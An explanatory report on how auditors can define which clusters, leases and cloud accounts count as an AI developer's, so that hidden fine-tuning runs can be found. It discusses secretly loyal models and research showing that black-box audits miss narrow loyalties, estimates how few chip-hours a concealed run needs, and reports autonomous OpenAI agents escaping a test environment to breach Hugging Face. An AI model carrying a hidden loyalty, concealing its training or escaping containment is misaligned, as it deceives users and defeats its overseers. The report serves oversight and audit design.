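# Defining the audit boundary around an AI developer's compute, clusters and cloud accounts

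## What is an audit boundary, and why does checking a model's training depend on it?

An audit boundary separates what an audit covers from what it leaves out. In a financial audit, the boundary includes companies, bank accounts and warehouses. In an audit of how a developer trained an AI model, it includes the legal entities, sites, clusters and cloud accounts where training could have taken place. The auditor compares the developer's description of how it made the model with records from that infrastructure, such as job logs, bills and saved files. A training run on a machine outside the boundary does not appear in those records.

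Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. People measure it in chips, chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) or arithmetic operations (FLOP). A cluster is a group of AI chips networked to work on one job, and a single data centre building may hold several. Developers that rent capacity reach it through cloud accounts. Providers grant access, send bills and keep logs by account, and one organisation may hold hundreds of them. A list of a developer's buildings therefore does not identify its clusters, and even a

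list that includes the clusters may miss most of the accounts.

Declared compute is what the developer has listed for the auditor. Reachable compute is everything on which the developer, or someone acting for it or inside it, could run a job on its models, whoever owns the hardware. The rest of this report is about the gap between the two. How much of the reachable compute counts as the developer's own depends on tests of ownership and control.

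In practice, the audited company often helps set the audit boundary. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes what happened after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days in OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions, agreed beforehand, and could not query the main model involved.

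### Fine-tuning and secret loyalty

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers save copies of the weights during training, and each copy is called a checkpoint. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a comparatively small set of examples to change its behaviour. Developers do this routinely, for instance to make a model follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests, so another round of fine-tuning is not unusual in itself.

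The worry is that someone could leave a round of training out of the records and use it to make the model serve an undisclosed person or organisation. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a foreign state or an executive at the developer itself. The accompanying post, *a research agenda for secret loyalties*, adds the condition that someone must have caused the disposition intentionally.

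That condition is hard to check from a model's answers. In July 2025, xAI's model Grok 4 turned out to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour and described it as an unintended by-product of the model's information about its own origins. A deliberate loyalty and an accidental one could produce the same transcripts. To tell them apart, an auditor would need to know about all the training the model had received.

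### What tests from outside can find

Testers usually look for a hidden disposition with a black-box test, in which they send the model prompts and read its replies without seeing the weights or training data. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave three small open models, of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, a loyalty to one politician that became active only with users who held extreme views in that politician's favour. They tried five fixed questioning techniques on each model, with 30 replies per technique, and varied how much the auditor knew in advance. The techniques exposed the loyalty in 0% of replies until the auditor knew the politician's identity. With that knowledge, the most successful technique on any of the models exposed it in 17% of replies.

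Thirty replies is a small sample, so seeing no detections is consistent with a true detection rate as high as 11% for a single technique, although pooling the five techniques lowers that limit to about 2%. The loyalty also appeared in only about 70% of the conversations that Lamerton and Roger wrote to elicit it, and less reliably when an automated auditing agent improvised its own conversations, even when the agent knew exactly what to look for. Tests are unlikely to catch behaviour that seldom occurs, but such behaviour also does less harm per conversation. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* is more optimistic about outside tests. It estimates that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty today, though perhaps not once models get better at hiding it. Both views can be right if broad loyalties, which would surface in many kinds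 of conversation, are easier to find than narrow ones.

Access to the model's internals helps. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only send prompts did not. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, in which the auditor briefly trains a small fraction of the model's parameters on open examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form picks it up with less training than one that does not. In one set of experiments, this method separated models with a planted behaviour from clean ones, which ten prompting attacks failed to do. The auditor no longer has to guess what triggers the behaviour, but still has to guess roughly what the behaviour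 is. For a secret loyalty, that probably requires some idea of the principal. Kane and colleagues have also not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

Success in finding one planted behaviour also does not reliably carry over to another. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) assembled 56 models with hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and found that auditors' success varied greatly with the technique used to train the behaviour in.

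These results support using a process audit, which checks how a developer made a model from code, logs, data and compute records. Lamerton and Roger's experiments provide some evidence that this can work. They mixed the examples used to train the loyalty into ordinary conversations and had a small language model rate samples of the mixture for anything concerning. When the planted examples made up about 3% of the data, one of the three conversations with the worst rating was planted, and a single such find is enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that subtler data might slip past such a monitor. A more basic limit is that the monitor needs to be given the right dataset. If the fine-tuning happened on an unlisted account, the auditor will read the data from every other run and find nothing wrong.

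Checking a model's training depends on records because the weights change at every step, so there is no approved version to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) contrast this in *AI Integrity* with a finished model, for which a developer can periodically compute a hash of the weights it is serving, a short fingerprint of the file, and compare it with the hash of the version it approved. For training, they suggest saving a snapshot at each step, possibly with the data batch and settings that produced it, but concede that storage would probably become a bottleneck. Even a perfect archive of these snapshots would cover only the training runs recorded in it.

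### Accuracy and completeness

A list is inaccurate if an entry is wrong, such as a cluster of 4,000 chips recorded as 2,000, or a fine-tuning job recorded as a routine evaluation. Even if every entry is correct, the list is incomplete if something that belongs on it is missing.

An auditor tests a list's accuracy and its completeness in opposite directions. To test accuracy, the auditor picks an entry and inspects the thing it describes. To test completeness, the auditor starts from evidence outside the list, such as a payment or a delivery of chips, and checks whether the list has a matching entry. Confirming all 40 clusters on a developer's list doesn't show whether the developer has a 41st.

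Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, build this distinction into a framework for checking whether states keep to rules on large-scale AI. They define a completeness check as a check that there are no omissions. The logic carries over to a single developer, with cloud accounts added to the clusters, and it comes down to three questions:

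- Are the declared uses of compute true, and do they comply with the rules? The developer must really have done the training it describes, and that training must have the required properties.
- Are there undeclared uses of declared clusters? Baker and colleagues label this subgoal 2.A.
- Are there undeclared clusters? This is subgoal 2.B, and it covers both an unlisted cluster inside a known data centre and one standing somewhere else entirely.

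If the declared uses comply and there are no undeclared uses anywhere, then every use complies. An auditor has to establish both conditions to draw that conclusion.

The main tool for 2.A is reconciliation, which means comparing two independent records of the same thing and explaining every difference. Suppose a developer declares three clusters with 10,000 chips in total, which can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the job logs account for 6.8 million, and idle time and maintenance account for the other 0.4 million, the developer has passed 2.A as well as any developer could.

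Now suppose someone at the same developer also used a rented account that nobody had listed. Its chip-hours are missing from both the capacity figure and the logs, so the two totals still come to 7.2 million. The totals are equally likely to match whether or not an undeclared cluster or account exists, so a match should not change the auditor's estimate of 2.B. Other evidence on the declared systems might change it, such as a record of a checkpoint copied to an unfamiliar address, but the auditor has to look for that separately.

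Baker and colleagues conclude that the chance of a regime of this kind catching a violator is roughly the chance on its weakest subgoal, because someone who wants to hide a violation will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. If the chance of detection is 95% under 2.A and 10% under 2.B, the audit as a whole offers about 10%, and raising the first figure to 99% would not change that. They note an exception for violators who spread small violations over several routes. Another exception, which matters more inside a company, is that some people can't choose their route freely. An employee who can read the weights only from a declared cluster, and cannot copy them out, has to do the work there, so a high chance of detection under 2.A is useful against that employee.

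### How small the run could be

A rule of thumb gives the arithmetic needed to train a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words it processes. Only active parameters count, because some models use just part of their weights for any given token. The six in the rule is the number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the rule and cites scaling studies from 2020 and 2022 for it.

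By the rule, fine-tuning a model with 100 billion active parameters on 100 million tokens, roughly 75 million English words, takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^8, or 6 × 10^19 FLOP. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need 150,000 seconds, or about 42 chip-hours.

The figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) puts the multiplier at between 5 and 8 for typical models, or 35 to 56 chip-hours. A common shortcut is to freeze the original weights and train only a small add-on. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) explains that this takes less computation because the frozen layers no longer need the step that works out changes to their own weights. The multiplier then falls towards four and the total towards 28. Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own output, raises the multiplier because the model must first generate the text and a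 reference copy must often process it too. Those two extra passes bring the multiplier to about ten and the total to near 70, before allowing for how inefficiently chips generate text. Failed attempts would add to this, and somebody who needed twenty tries would use around 830 chip-hours.

The minimum number of chips depends on memory rather than the amount of arithmetic. At two bytes each, 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes, and many AI chips hold 80. Conventional full fine-tuning also stores several working values for every weight, which commonly brings the total to about 16 bytes per weight, or 1.6 terabytes for this model. That would take at least 20 such chips, which could finish the job in a little over two hours. A model with additional, inactive weights needs memory for those too, while training only an add-on needs much less. In each case, the run fits on a few servers for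 part of a day.

Baker and colleagues address large-scale training, by which they mean thousands of high-end chips working for several months. At the bottom of that range, 2,000 chips running for 60 days use 2.9 million chip-hours, about 69,000 times as many as the fine-tuning run above.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many verification methods rely on random sampling and approximation, which may not distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. A rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data would fall within their scope, but a rule about 100% of it might not, because breaking it could take very little compute. The remaining data could be enough to train in a secret loyalty. Baker and colleagues left out small-scale activity partly by choice, to avoid intruding on minor clusters and consumer hardware. They think security features on chips, or taps on the network between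 chips, might still work for small deployments of frontier models. They expect less of power meters and similar sensors, because small jobs can fall within the margin of error, and less of whistleblowers and interviews, because so few people need to be involved.

The same size threshold applies in proposals for auditing companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of assurance. An audit at either of the lower two cannot detect undisclosed training runs. An audit at the third can detect major ones if compute accounting is adequate, and the paper's example of a conclusion at this level is that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed size. Only the fourth level is meant to detect relatively small hidden runs. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the fourth level was not yet technically feasible, but thought it could be in late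 2027 if serious investment began soon.

Even if the reconciliation for the developer with 10,000 chips balanced to within 1%, 72,000 chip-hours a month would be unexplained, enough for about 1,700 runs of 42 chip-hours each. That remainder covers only the clusters the auditor knows about. For other clusters, the auditor has no total to reconcile against, and an auditor who borrows methods designed for large hidden training runs has to use them there to find runs tens of thousands of times smaller.

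## Which computing resources count as the developer's?

An AI developer may own one cluster, rent another from a cloud company and share a third with a partner, while its researchers have logins at universities and other labs. The auditor and the developer have to agree which of these belong on the list before anyone can check that the list is complete. Five tests could decide it:

- Legal ownership: the developer, or a company in its group, holds title to the hardware.
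- Financial control: the hardware belongs to an entity that the developer includes in its consolidated accounts, which present a parent company and its subsidiaries as one business.
- Operational control: the developer sets the policies for the resource and directs its day-to-day running.
- Contractual right of use: a contract entitles the developer to run jobs on the resource.
- Practical reach: someone at the developer, or acting for it, holds working credentials for the resource and could place the model's weights there.

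Accountants, security assessors and companies that report greenhouse gas emissions have had to settle similar questions. Their rules suggest where each test is likely to fail.

### Ownership and financial control

Ownership is the easiest test to document, because a purchase leaves an invoice, a delivery record and an entry in the company's asset register. It also covers chips that the developer has bought and not yet switched on. But it excludes rented capacity, on which several leading developers do much of their training, and includes machines that the developer has leased to somebody else and can no longer log in to.

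An auditor may know where a data centre is without knowing who operates it, so listing sites by country would not fill the gap. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, reviewed 775 data centre projects outside the United States and estimated that US companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment value.

Financial control is a broader test than ownership because it depends on who makes the decisions, not just who holds the shares. The main international rule is the International Accounting Standards Board's *IFRS 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011). Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1254/2012* (2012), which brought the standard into EU law, an investor controls another company only if it meets three conditions. It must have power over the activities that most affect the company's returns, its own returns must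 vary with the company's performance, and it must be able to use its power to change its own returns.

An investor can have power over a company without owning a majority of its shares. In one worked example, an investor with 40% of the votes has power because an agreement lets it appoint, remove and pay the managers, even if it has never done so. By the same reasoning, a developer could not take a data centre company off the list by selling its stake down to 40% while keeping the right to choose the managers.

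American rules moved in this direction after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron had kept debts and losses out of its accounts by placing them in special purpose entities, companies set up for a narrow task such as holding one investment. Under the accounting practice of the time, a sponsor could leave such an entity out of its accounts if an independent investor controlled it and had put in equity worth at least 3% of its assets. One of Enron's entities, Chewco, fell short of the 3% because part of its supposedly outside equity depended on cash from a partnership with Enron. Enron had to restate its accounts back to 1997.

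In 2003 the US Financial Accounting Standards Board responded with Interpretation 46, which introduced the variable interest entity. Broadly, this is an entity with too little equity to finance itself without more support, or one whose shareholders lack the usual powers and risks of owners. Whichever company stood to absorb most of the entity's expected losses, or receive most of its expected gains, had to consolidate it, regardless of its share of the votes. In 2009 the board replaced that calculation with a judgement. A company now consolidates the entity if it can direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance and has a potentially significant stake in the losses or benefits.

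The 3% rule had given companies a threshold to structure their deals around. If an audit boundary excluded every joint venture in which the developer held less than 20%, many developers would probably respond the same way and take 19% stakes.

Even the stricter rules depend on financial returns, though, and someone who wants to plant a secret loyalty may not need any from the machines. The rules also allow at most one controller. Under IFRS 10, if two partners must agree on every important decision, neither controls the venture, and each accounts for its interest under other standards. A data centre run this way could be missing from both partners' lists of controlled companies even though engineers from both use it every day.

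A supplier's dependence on its main customer does not give that customer control without other rights. A small cloud company that sells nearly all its capacity to one developer would therefore stay outside the boundary, although it might find that developer hard to refuse. Under IFRS 10, however, such dependence is a possible sign of power, as is having managers who used to work for the investor. An auditor could use the same signs to choose which suppliers to examine more closely.

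### Operational control

Companies that report their emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used standard, need a rule for factories and offices they share with other companies. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025) sets out the three approaches they can currently choose from. Under equity share, a company reports emissions in proportion to its stake. Under financial control, it reports all the emissions of any operation whose financial and operating policies it can direct for its own economic benefit. Under operational control, it reports all the emissions of any operation where it has full authority to introduce and implement operating policies.

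The choice of approach can greatly change how much a company reports. Deloitte's *2.3 Control Approach* gives an example in which two companies each own half of a joint venture, and one of them has total financial control. That company reports 100% of the venture's emissions under the financial control approach, but would report 50% under equity share.

Equity share, which assigns a company part of a venture in proportion to its ownership, makes sense for reporting emissions but not for auditing compute. If a developer owns half of a venture with 10,000 chips, a fine-tuning run on 20 of them does not belong to either half, so the auditor needs the logs for all 10,000. Even for emissions, only 2% of the companies that disclosed publicly through the reporting platform CDP in 2023 used equity share, and the current drafts would abolish it.

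Operational control suits an audit better. It covers a cluster that the developer's engineers run but a landlord owns, and the company that runs a cluster usually holds its job logs. It is harder to apply to cloud accounts, because the provider operates the building, the network and the machines while the customer decides which jobs to run. Either could claim or deny control, depending on whether "the operation" means the data centre or the job.

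GHG Protocol has tried to clear up this kind of ambiguity with a draft that would replace "full authority" with the "power or practical ability" to direct policies, processes or day-to-day activities, regardless of legal ownership. Where several parties are involved, the one with the greatest power would have operational control. The wording could still change, since GHG Protocol (2026) now plans the public consultation for the second quarter of 2027.

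Picking a single controller makes sense for emissions, because otherwise two companies could both report the same tonne. In an audit of training, double counting does little harm, because it only means that two auditors look at the same cluster. The greater risk is that two developers who share a cluster each leave it to the other to list, and nobody audits it. An audit boundary should therefore include any resource the developer has enough control over to run a job, even if somebody else has more control.

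### Contractual right of use

A right-of-use test covers most of the rented capacity that an ownership test leaves out. It includes leased clusters, reserved cloud capacity and pay-as-you-go accounts, provided the developer is the customer. Each arrangement also involves a document the auditor can look for, either a signed contract or accepted terms of service.

A test based on the developer's balance sheet, rather than on its contracts, would miss much of the compute the developer rents, including any account opened for only an afternoon. Companies can generally keep leases of 12 months or less off their balance sheets. Many cloud rentals do not count as leases under accounting rules, because the provider can move the customer from one machine to another.

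The working group revising the emissions standard faced the same problem in July 2026. According to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026), several members objected that a balance-sheet test would exclude assets that a company operates under short-term or low-value leases. One worried that companies could report lower direct emissions by leasing equipment instead of owning it, without emitting any less. In an indicative poll of 42 members, 13 still preferred the balance sheet, 9 preferred right of use, 12 wanted the answer to depend on the company's chosen approach, and 8 abstained. Supporters of alignment with financial accounting valued consistency and ease of use. These aims are reasonable for comparing thousands of companies, but they carry less weight in an audit of one developer, where a short lease may cover the computing resources that matter.

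A large developer allowed to exclude just 1% of its compute from an audit could leave out many fine-tuning runs. The 2025 drafts from GHG Protocol would let companies omit up to that share of their direct emissions. One member of the working group pointed out in July that companies might apply the threshold before settling the boundary, which could open a loophole. An auditor who allows any exclusions should make the developer list all its compute first and then justify each omission.

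Renting also leaves some of the evidence with another company. Auditors of service companies face this problem in SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant examines a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* describes two ways management can deal with a subcontractor.

 Under the inclusive method, the subcontractor's controls are part of the examination. Under the carve-out method, the examination leaves them out.

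Under the carve-out method, the company must still describe what the subcontractor does and which types of controls it expects the subcontractor to have, according to *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*, a guide from the accounting firm Schneider Downs. The inclusive method requires the subcontractor's agreement and access to its staff and systems. According to Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports*, that cooperation is hard to get from large infrastructure providers with thousands of customers.

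A developer that rents from a large cloud company would therefore probably choose the carve-out. That may be tolerable for the locks on the data centre's doors, which the provider's own auditor can examine. But it works poorly for checking completeness, because the provider's list of the developer's accounts is one of the few records that could reveal a missing account. A broader examination, SOC for Cybersecurity, is a better model. According to the *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), management in that examination is responsible for every control in its security programme, including those that a third party performs.

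A test based on right of use misses accounts for which the developer is not the customer. For example, an employee can pay for an account with a personal card, or another lab can lend a login without a contract.

### Practical reach

Reach covers those cases because it starts from what people can do. The nearest precedent is FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies. Its *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a cloud provider to include every resource that is likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. For third-party resources that meet this condition, the provider must document how and why it uses them and what it does to reduce the risk.

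If model weights replaced federal data, the rule would cover every resource likely to handle the weights or affect their integrity, including training clusters, storage servers and the software that selects a checkpoint for release. But the word "likely" would exclude an employee's personal account, which is not likely to handle the weights, and resources used for a hidden run, which the developer's normal procedures would give no one reason to expect. Changing "likely" to "could" would include the account, but also a great many other resources.

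Earlier FedRAMP documents contain exclusions that would be risky to copy. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2025) quotes a federal definition of the authorization boundary as the set of components that an official approves for use, excluding connected systems that have their own authorization. FedRAMP's *RFC-0004 Boundary Policy*, a draft for public comment, gives corporate email and development environments as examples of services that may stay outside the boundary. Excluding them is reasonable if no federal data goes there, but AI researchers fine-tune models in the development environment, so an audit that copied this exclusion could miss that work.

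Guidance written for AI audits assumes that the developer's computing environments have already been identified. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) asks auditors to confirm that training environments are in scope and to check the inventory of models against training job logs. Those logs come from environments the auditor already knows about, so the check cannot determine which environments belong in the audit.

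A boundary based on reach has no natural limit, because access is easy to create. IFRS 10 addresses a similar problem with rights that an investor does not hold yet. In one example, shareholders need 30 days' notice to hold a meeting that could change a company's policies. An investor whose contract to buy a majority of the shares completes in 25 days already has power, because the existing shareholders cannot meet before then. An investor whose contract completes in six months does not yet have power. The same reasoning would exclude very little compute, because someone who can copy the weights out may be able to open a new cloud account the same day. Every provider that accepts new customers would therefore be inside the boundary.

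A workable version of the test would count only credentials that existed at some point during the audit period. The ability to create new ones is better reported and fixed as a weakness in the developer's security than treated as an endless list of potential accounts. This makes the boundary finite, but the developer can't trace it from its contracts and accounts alone.

### Six hard cases

The table applies the tests to six arrangements, assuming ordinary contract terms. The university's credits are a gift from the developer, and the employee opened the personal account without the company's involvement.

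| Resource | Legal ownership | Financial control | Operational control | Right of use | Practical reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster leased from a rival | No | No | If the developer runs it | Yes | Yes |
| Joint-venture data centre | In part | If the developer controls the venture | If the developer runs it | If the agreement gives it capacity | If its staff have logins |
| Cloud provider hosting the model for its own customers | No | No | No | Usually no | If the developer's staff can run jobs there |
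| Cloud credits given to a university group | No | No | No | Usually no | If the developer's staff share the group's access and can send weights |
| Outside evaluator's cluster holding the weights | No | No | No | No | If the developer's staff, or someone acting for them, can train there |
| Employee's personal account | No | No | No | No | If the employee can copy the weights out |

The ownership test covers only part of one case. The right-of-use test adds the leased cluster and, usually, the joint venture. The other four cases count only under the reach test, and the conditions in the reach column depend on logins and permissions that may not appear in any contract.

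Small differences in the paperwork can change whether a resource counts as the developer's. If the university's credits come out of the developer's own cloud contract, the group may be working in an account where the developer is the customer, and the right-of-use test would then include that account.

The cloud provider and the evaluator already hold the weights, so the person best placed to alter them may work for neither the developer nor anyone acting for it. A boundary based only on reach, meaning what the developer's people can do, would miss that person. The FedRAMP approach of following the data suggests adding to the list any place that holds a full copy of the weights, whoever has the credentials.

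The provider's copy is the more urgent case because the provider serves it to customers, so an alteration would affect them directly. An altered copy on the evaluator's cluster would not affect the developer's users unless somebody brought it back and released it.

### A two-tier boundary

Defining the boundary by reach fits the threat best, but an auditor cannot fully reconcile every machine on which someone has a login. NIST, the US standards institute, describes a similar trade-off for security work in its *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*. Boundaries that are too wide make the work needlessly complex, while boundaries that are too narrow leave an organisation with more systems to manage separately. NIST's usual answer is to group things under the same direct management, meaning common budgetary, programmatic or operational authority. In a training audit,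 that would leave out most of the hard cases, and too narrow a boundary would lead to a missed run rather than extra administration.

A compromise is to sort resources into two tiers. The first tier would contain every resource that passes any of the four tests based on ownership, control or contract, and any outside host that serves the model to users. The auditor would reconcile all capacity in this tier against the logs. The second tier would be a register of resources that are merely reachable or that hold a copy of the weights for a purpose other than serving users. Each entry would record who holds the credentials, the reason for the access, the dates, whether the weights had been there, and who could release the logs. The auditor would check a selection of entries in detail.

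Draft rules in both neighbouring fields take a similar approach. The GHG Protocol drafts recommend financial control as the main boundary. If the main figure gives an incomplete picture, they recommend separately reporting emissions that fall only under operational control. Under FedRAMP's draft policy, assessors test everything inside the boundary and review its connections to outside systems.

The obvious objection is that anyone who knows about the two tiers will use the second to hide a run. Suppose the register has 200 entries, one of which was used for a hidden run, and the auditor checks 20 at random. If a detailed check of the right entry would detect the run 80% of the time, the chance of finding it is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%. Raising that to 50% would take 125 checks, and the second tier would then no longer be much less work than the first.

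Choosing entries by risk helps more than adding checks. If only 30 of the 200 entries belong to people or organisations that can obtain the weights, the run must be on one of those 30. Twenty checks among them would have a 20/30 × 0.8, or about 53%, chance of finding it. This assumes the developer's access records are accurate. The developer can also shorten the list by closing unused accounts and restricting who can copy weights out, which reduces both the risk and the auditor's work.

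Entries should be able to move between tiers. If an auditor finds that the weights reached a university account for no recorded reason, that account should get a full reconciliation. The register also has to cover the whole audit period, since an account opened on Monday and closed on Tuesday would not appear in a list drawn up on Friday. None of this helps with an account that is missing from the register, because the auditor cannot select it, however well they sample.

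It therefore matters who draws the boundary. A SOC 2 company's management chooses between inclusion and carve-out, a FedRAMP provider determines its own service's scope, and a company reporting emissions picks its own approach. The emissions drafts at least require a company that departs from the recommended approach to explain why, and they recommend comparing what falls under financial control with what falls under operational control in that explanation.

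An auditor could also ask the developer for a separate list under each of the five tests, drawn up by different departments where possible. The finance team would list the computing resources the company owns and consolidates, the legal team would list those it has contracts to use, and the security team would list those for which the company's staff hold credentials. If a cluster is on the security team's list but not the legal team's, it may be a harmless collaboration, but somebody at the developer should be able to explain it.

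## How could company-level arrangements put compute outside the audit?

Leading AI developers in late 2026 get compute from several sources at once, including sites they own, long leases, competing cloud providers and rival developers. Google, Meta and SpaceX own large data centres. SpaceX merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026 and now develops the Grok models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rents nearly everything. Its contracts are unusually well documented because it is preparing to sell shares to the public, which under US law requires filing a registration statement, known as an S-1.

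*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by June 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) mentions further deals with two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. Anthropic also buys capacity at short notice, and spent about $5 billion that way in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

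Long leases account for much of the rest. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a scheme called Anthropic Direct, in which partner companies find the site and the power and run the data centre, and Anthropic leases the computing hardware inside.

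Anthropic rents compute from SpaceX, a direct competitor. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Later that month, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the three-year price of an expanded deal. By October the deal had grown to as much as $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's comparison of the two companies' filings. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. Anthropic's list of compute could therefore shrink by hundreds of thousands of chips within a few months.

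OpenAI has a similar mix of suppliers. In September 2025 it said its agreement with Oracle was worth more than $300 billion over five years. In October it committed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, and in November it signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon, which they expanded by $100 billion in February 2026. CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, said its contracts with OpenAI were worth up to $22.4 billion. These are the announced amounts, and the companies may have renegotiated some of them since.

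Such totals are little help in working out how many clusters a developer has. In late October Forlini put Anthropic's commitments at between $542 billion and $567 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) took its $900.9 billion figure from an amendment dated 10 November, and Anthropic filed another amendment a week later. Part of the difference comes from new contracts and part from what each total includes. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that $213.8 billion of the commitments depended on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or came with a right to terminate. Some contracts therefore cover machines that aren't yet in place, while a short rental can begin and end between two filings.

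### From the building to the job

Several companies can stand between the owner of a data centre and a training job that runs in it. The table shows this chain for a fully rented cluster. Here, a project is a subdivision of a cloud account with its own budget and permissions, and a job is a single run.

| Link | What it provides | Records that usually exist |
|---|---|---|
| Building owner | Site, building and power connection | Property lease, electricity bills |
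| Operator | Day-to-day running of the site | Equipment inventory, repair tickets, visitor logs |
| Chip lessor | The chips themselves | Lease schedule, serial numbers, insurance |
| Cloud provider or reseller | Access to the chips as a service | Contract, customer file, invoices |
| Account | Logins and billing for one customer | Access logs, itemised bill, list of administrators |
| Project | A budget and permissions for one team | Chip-hours used, storage, names of members |
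| Job | One run | Start and end times, chips used, code version, saved checkpoints |

Different companies can fill each of the first four positions. Anthropic's filing names Fluidstack as a provider of data centre development and operations, according to Global Data Center Hub, and Anthropic leases equipment from the chip company Broadcom. An operator can also provide useful evidence once the chips are installed. Richardson and colleagues argue that governments could use operators to regulate computing resources already installed abroad, which export controls can no longer block.

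Nobody in the chain normally holds all of these records. The building owner knows how much power the tenant draws but not what the tenant runs. Colossus 1 has over 220,000 chips and more than 300 megawatts of power, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, so a fine-tuning run on 20 chips would take about 27 kilowatts, or 0.009% of the total, for a couple of hours. The job log shows what ran but may identify the machines only by an internal code.

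An auditor can trace a job back to a building only if neighbouring records share details, such as an account number printed on both an invoice and a usage log. If an invoice reads only "cloud services, March", the auditor can confirm the payment but not which account it was for. Company names can also make records hard to match. Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX are with SpaceX.AI LLC, and the Fluidstack company in its filing is Fluidstack USA I Inc. A search for the familiar name could miss a contract or a supplier's affiliate, so the auditor should match companies by registration number where possible.

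### A cluster missing from the asset list

A developer may leave a cluster off the list it gives the auditor even though it owns the cluster, pays for its power and has its own engineers log in to it. The omission can be innocent, because companies keep asset lists for other purposes. A finance department tracks the cost and depreciation of servers, so its register might show $40 million of "server equipment" without identifying the cluster they belong to. The main inventory may also omit machines that hardware teams keep for testing, or a small cluster that came with a company the developer bought last year.

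Fast growth makes the inventory harder to keep accurate. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available and commits to buildings before choosing their chips. An inventory that was correct when the developer signed a lease may be wrong by the time the first machines run.

A forgotten cluster still leaves evidence in many places. The seller has an invoice, the delivery company has a receipt, and the chip maker may have serial numbers under warranty. Somebody pays for electricity and repairs. Even 20 current AI chips with their servers cost several hundred thousand dollars, so the purchase should appear in the developer's ledger.

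The main company's records are therefore more useful here than in the other arrangements, but the asset list alone will not reveal the cluster. An auditor who can also search payments, deliveries and repair contracts has a reasonable chance of finding it. To learn what jobs it ran, the auditor still needs the cluster's own logs, which the engineers may have wiped when they reassigned the machines.

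### Capacity rented through a separate contract or reseller

When a developer rents compute, the cloud provider or its supplier owns the machines. Sometimes the developer rents through a reseller, which buys capacity from providers and bills the developer for it. The team that asked for the capacity usually holds the credentials, and it may not be in the department that manages the main cloud contracts.

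Developers have good reasons to buy compute through resellers. According to Anthropic's filing, demand for its models consistently exceeds the compute available, and a team facing a shortage will get chips wherever it can. A reseller may offer a discount, a bill in the local currency or capacity that is available this week.

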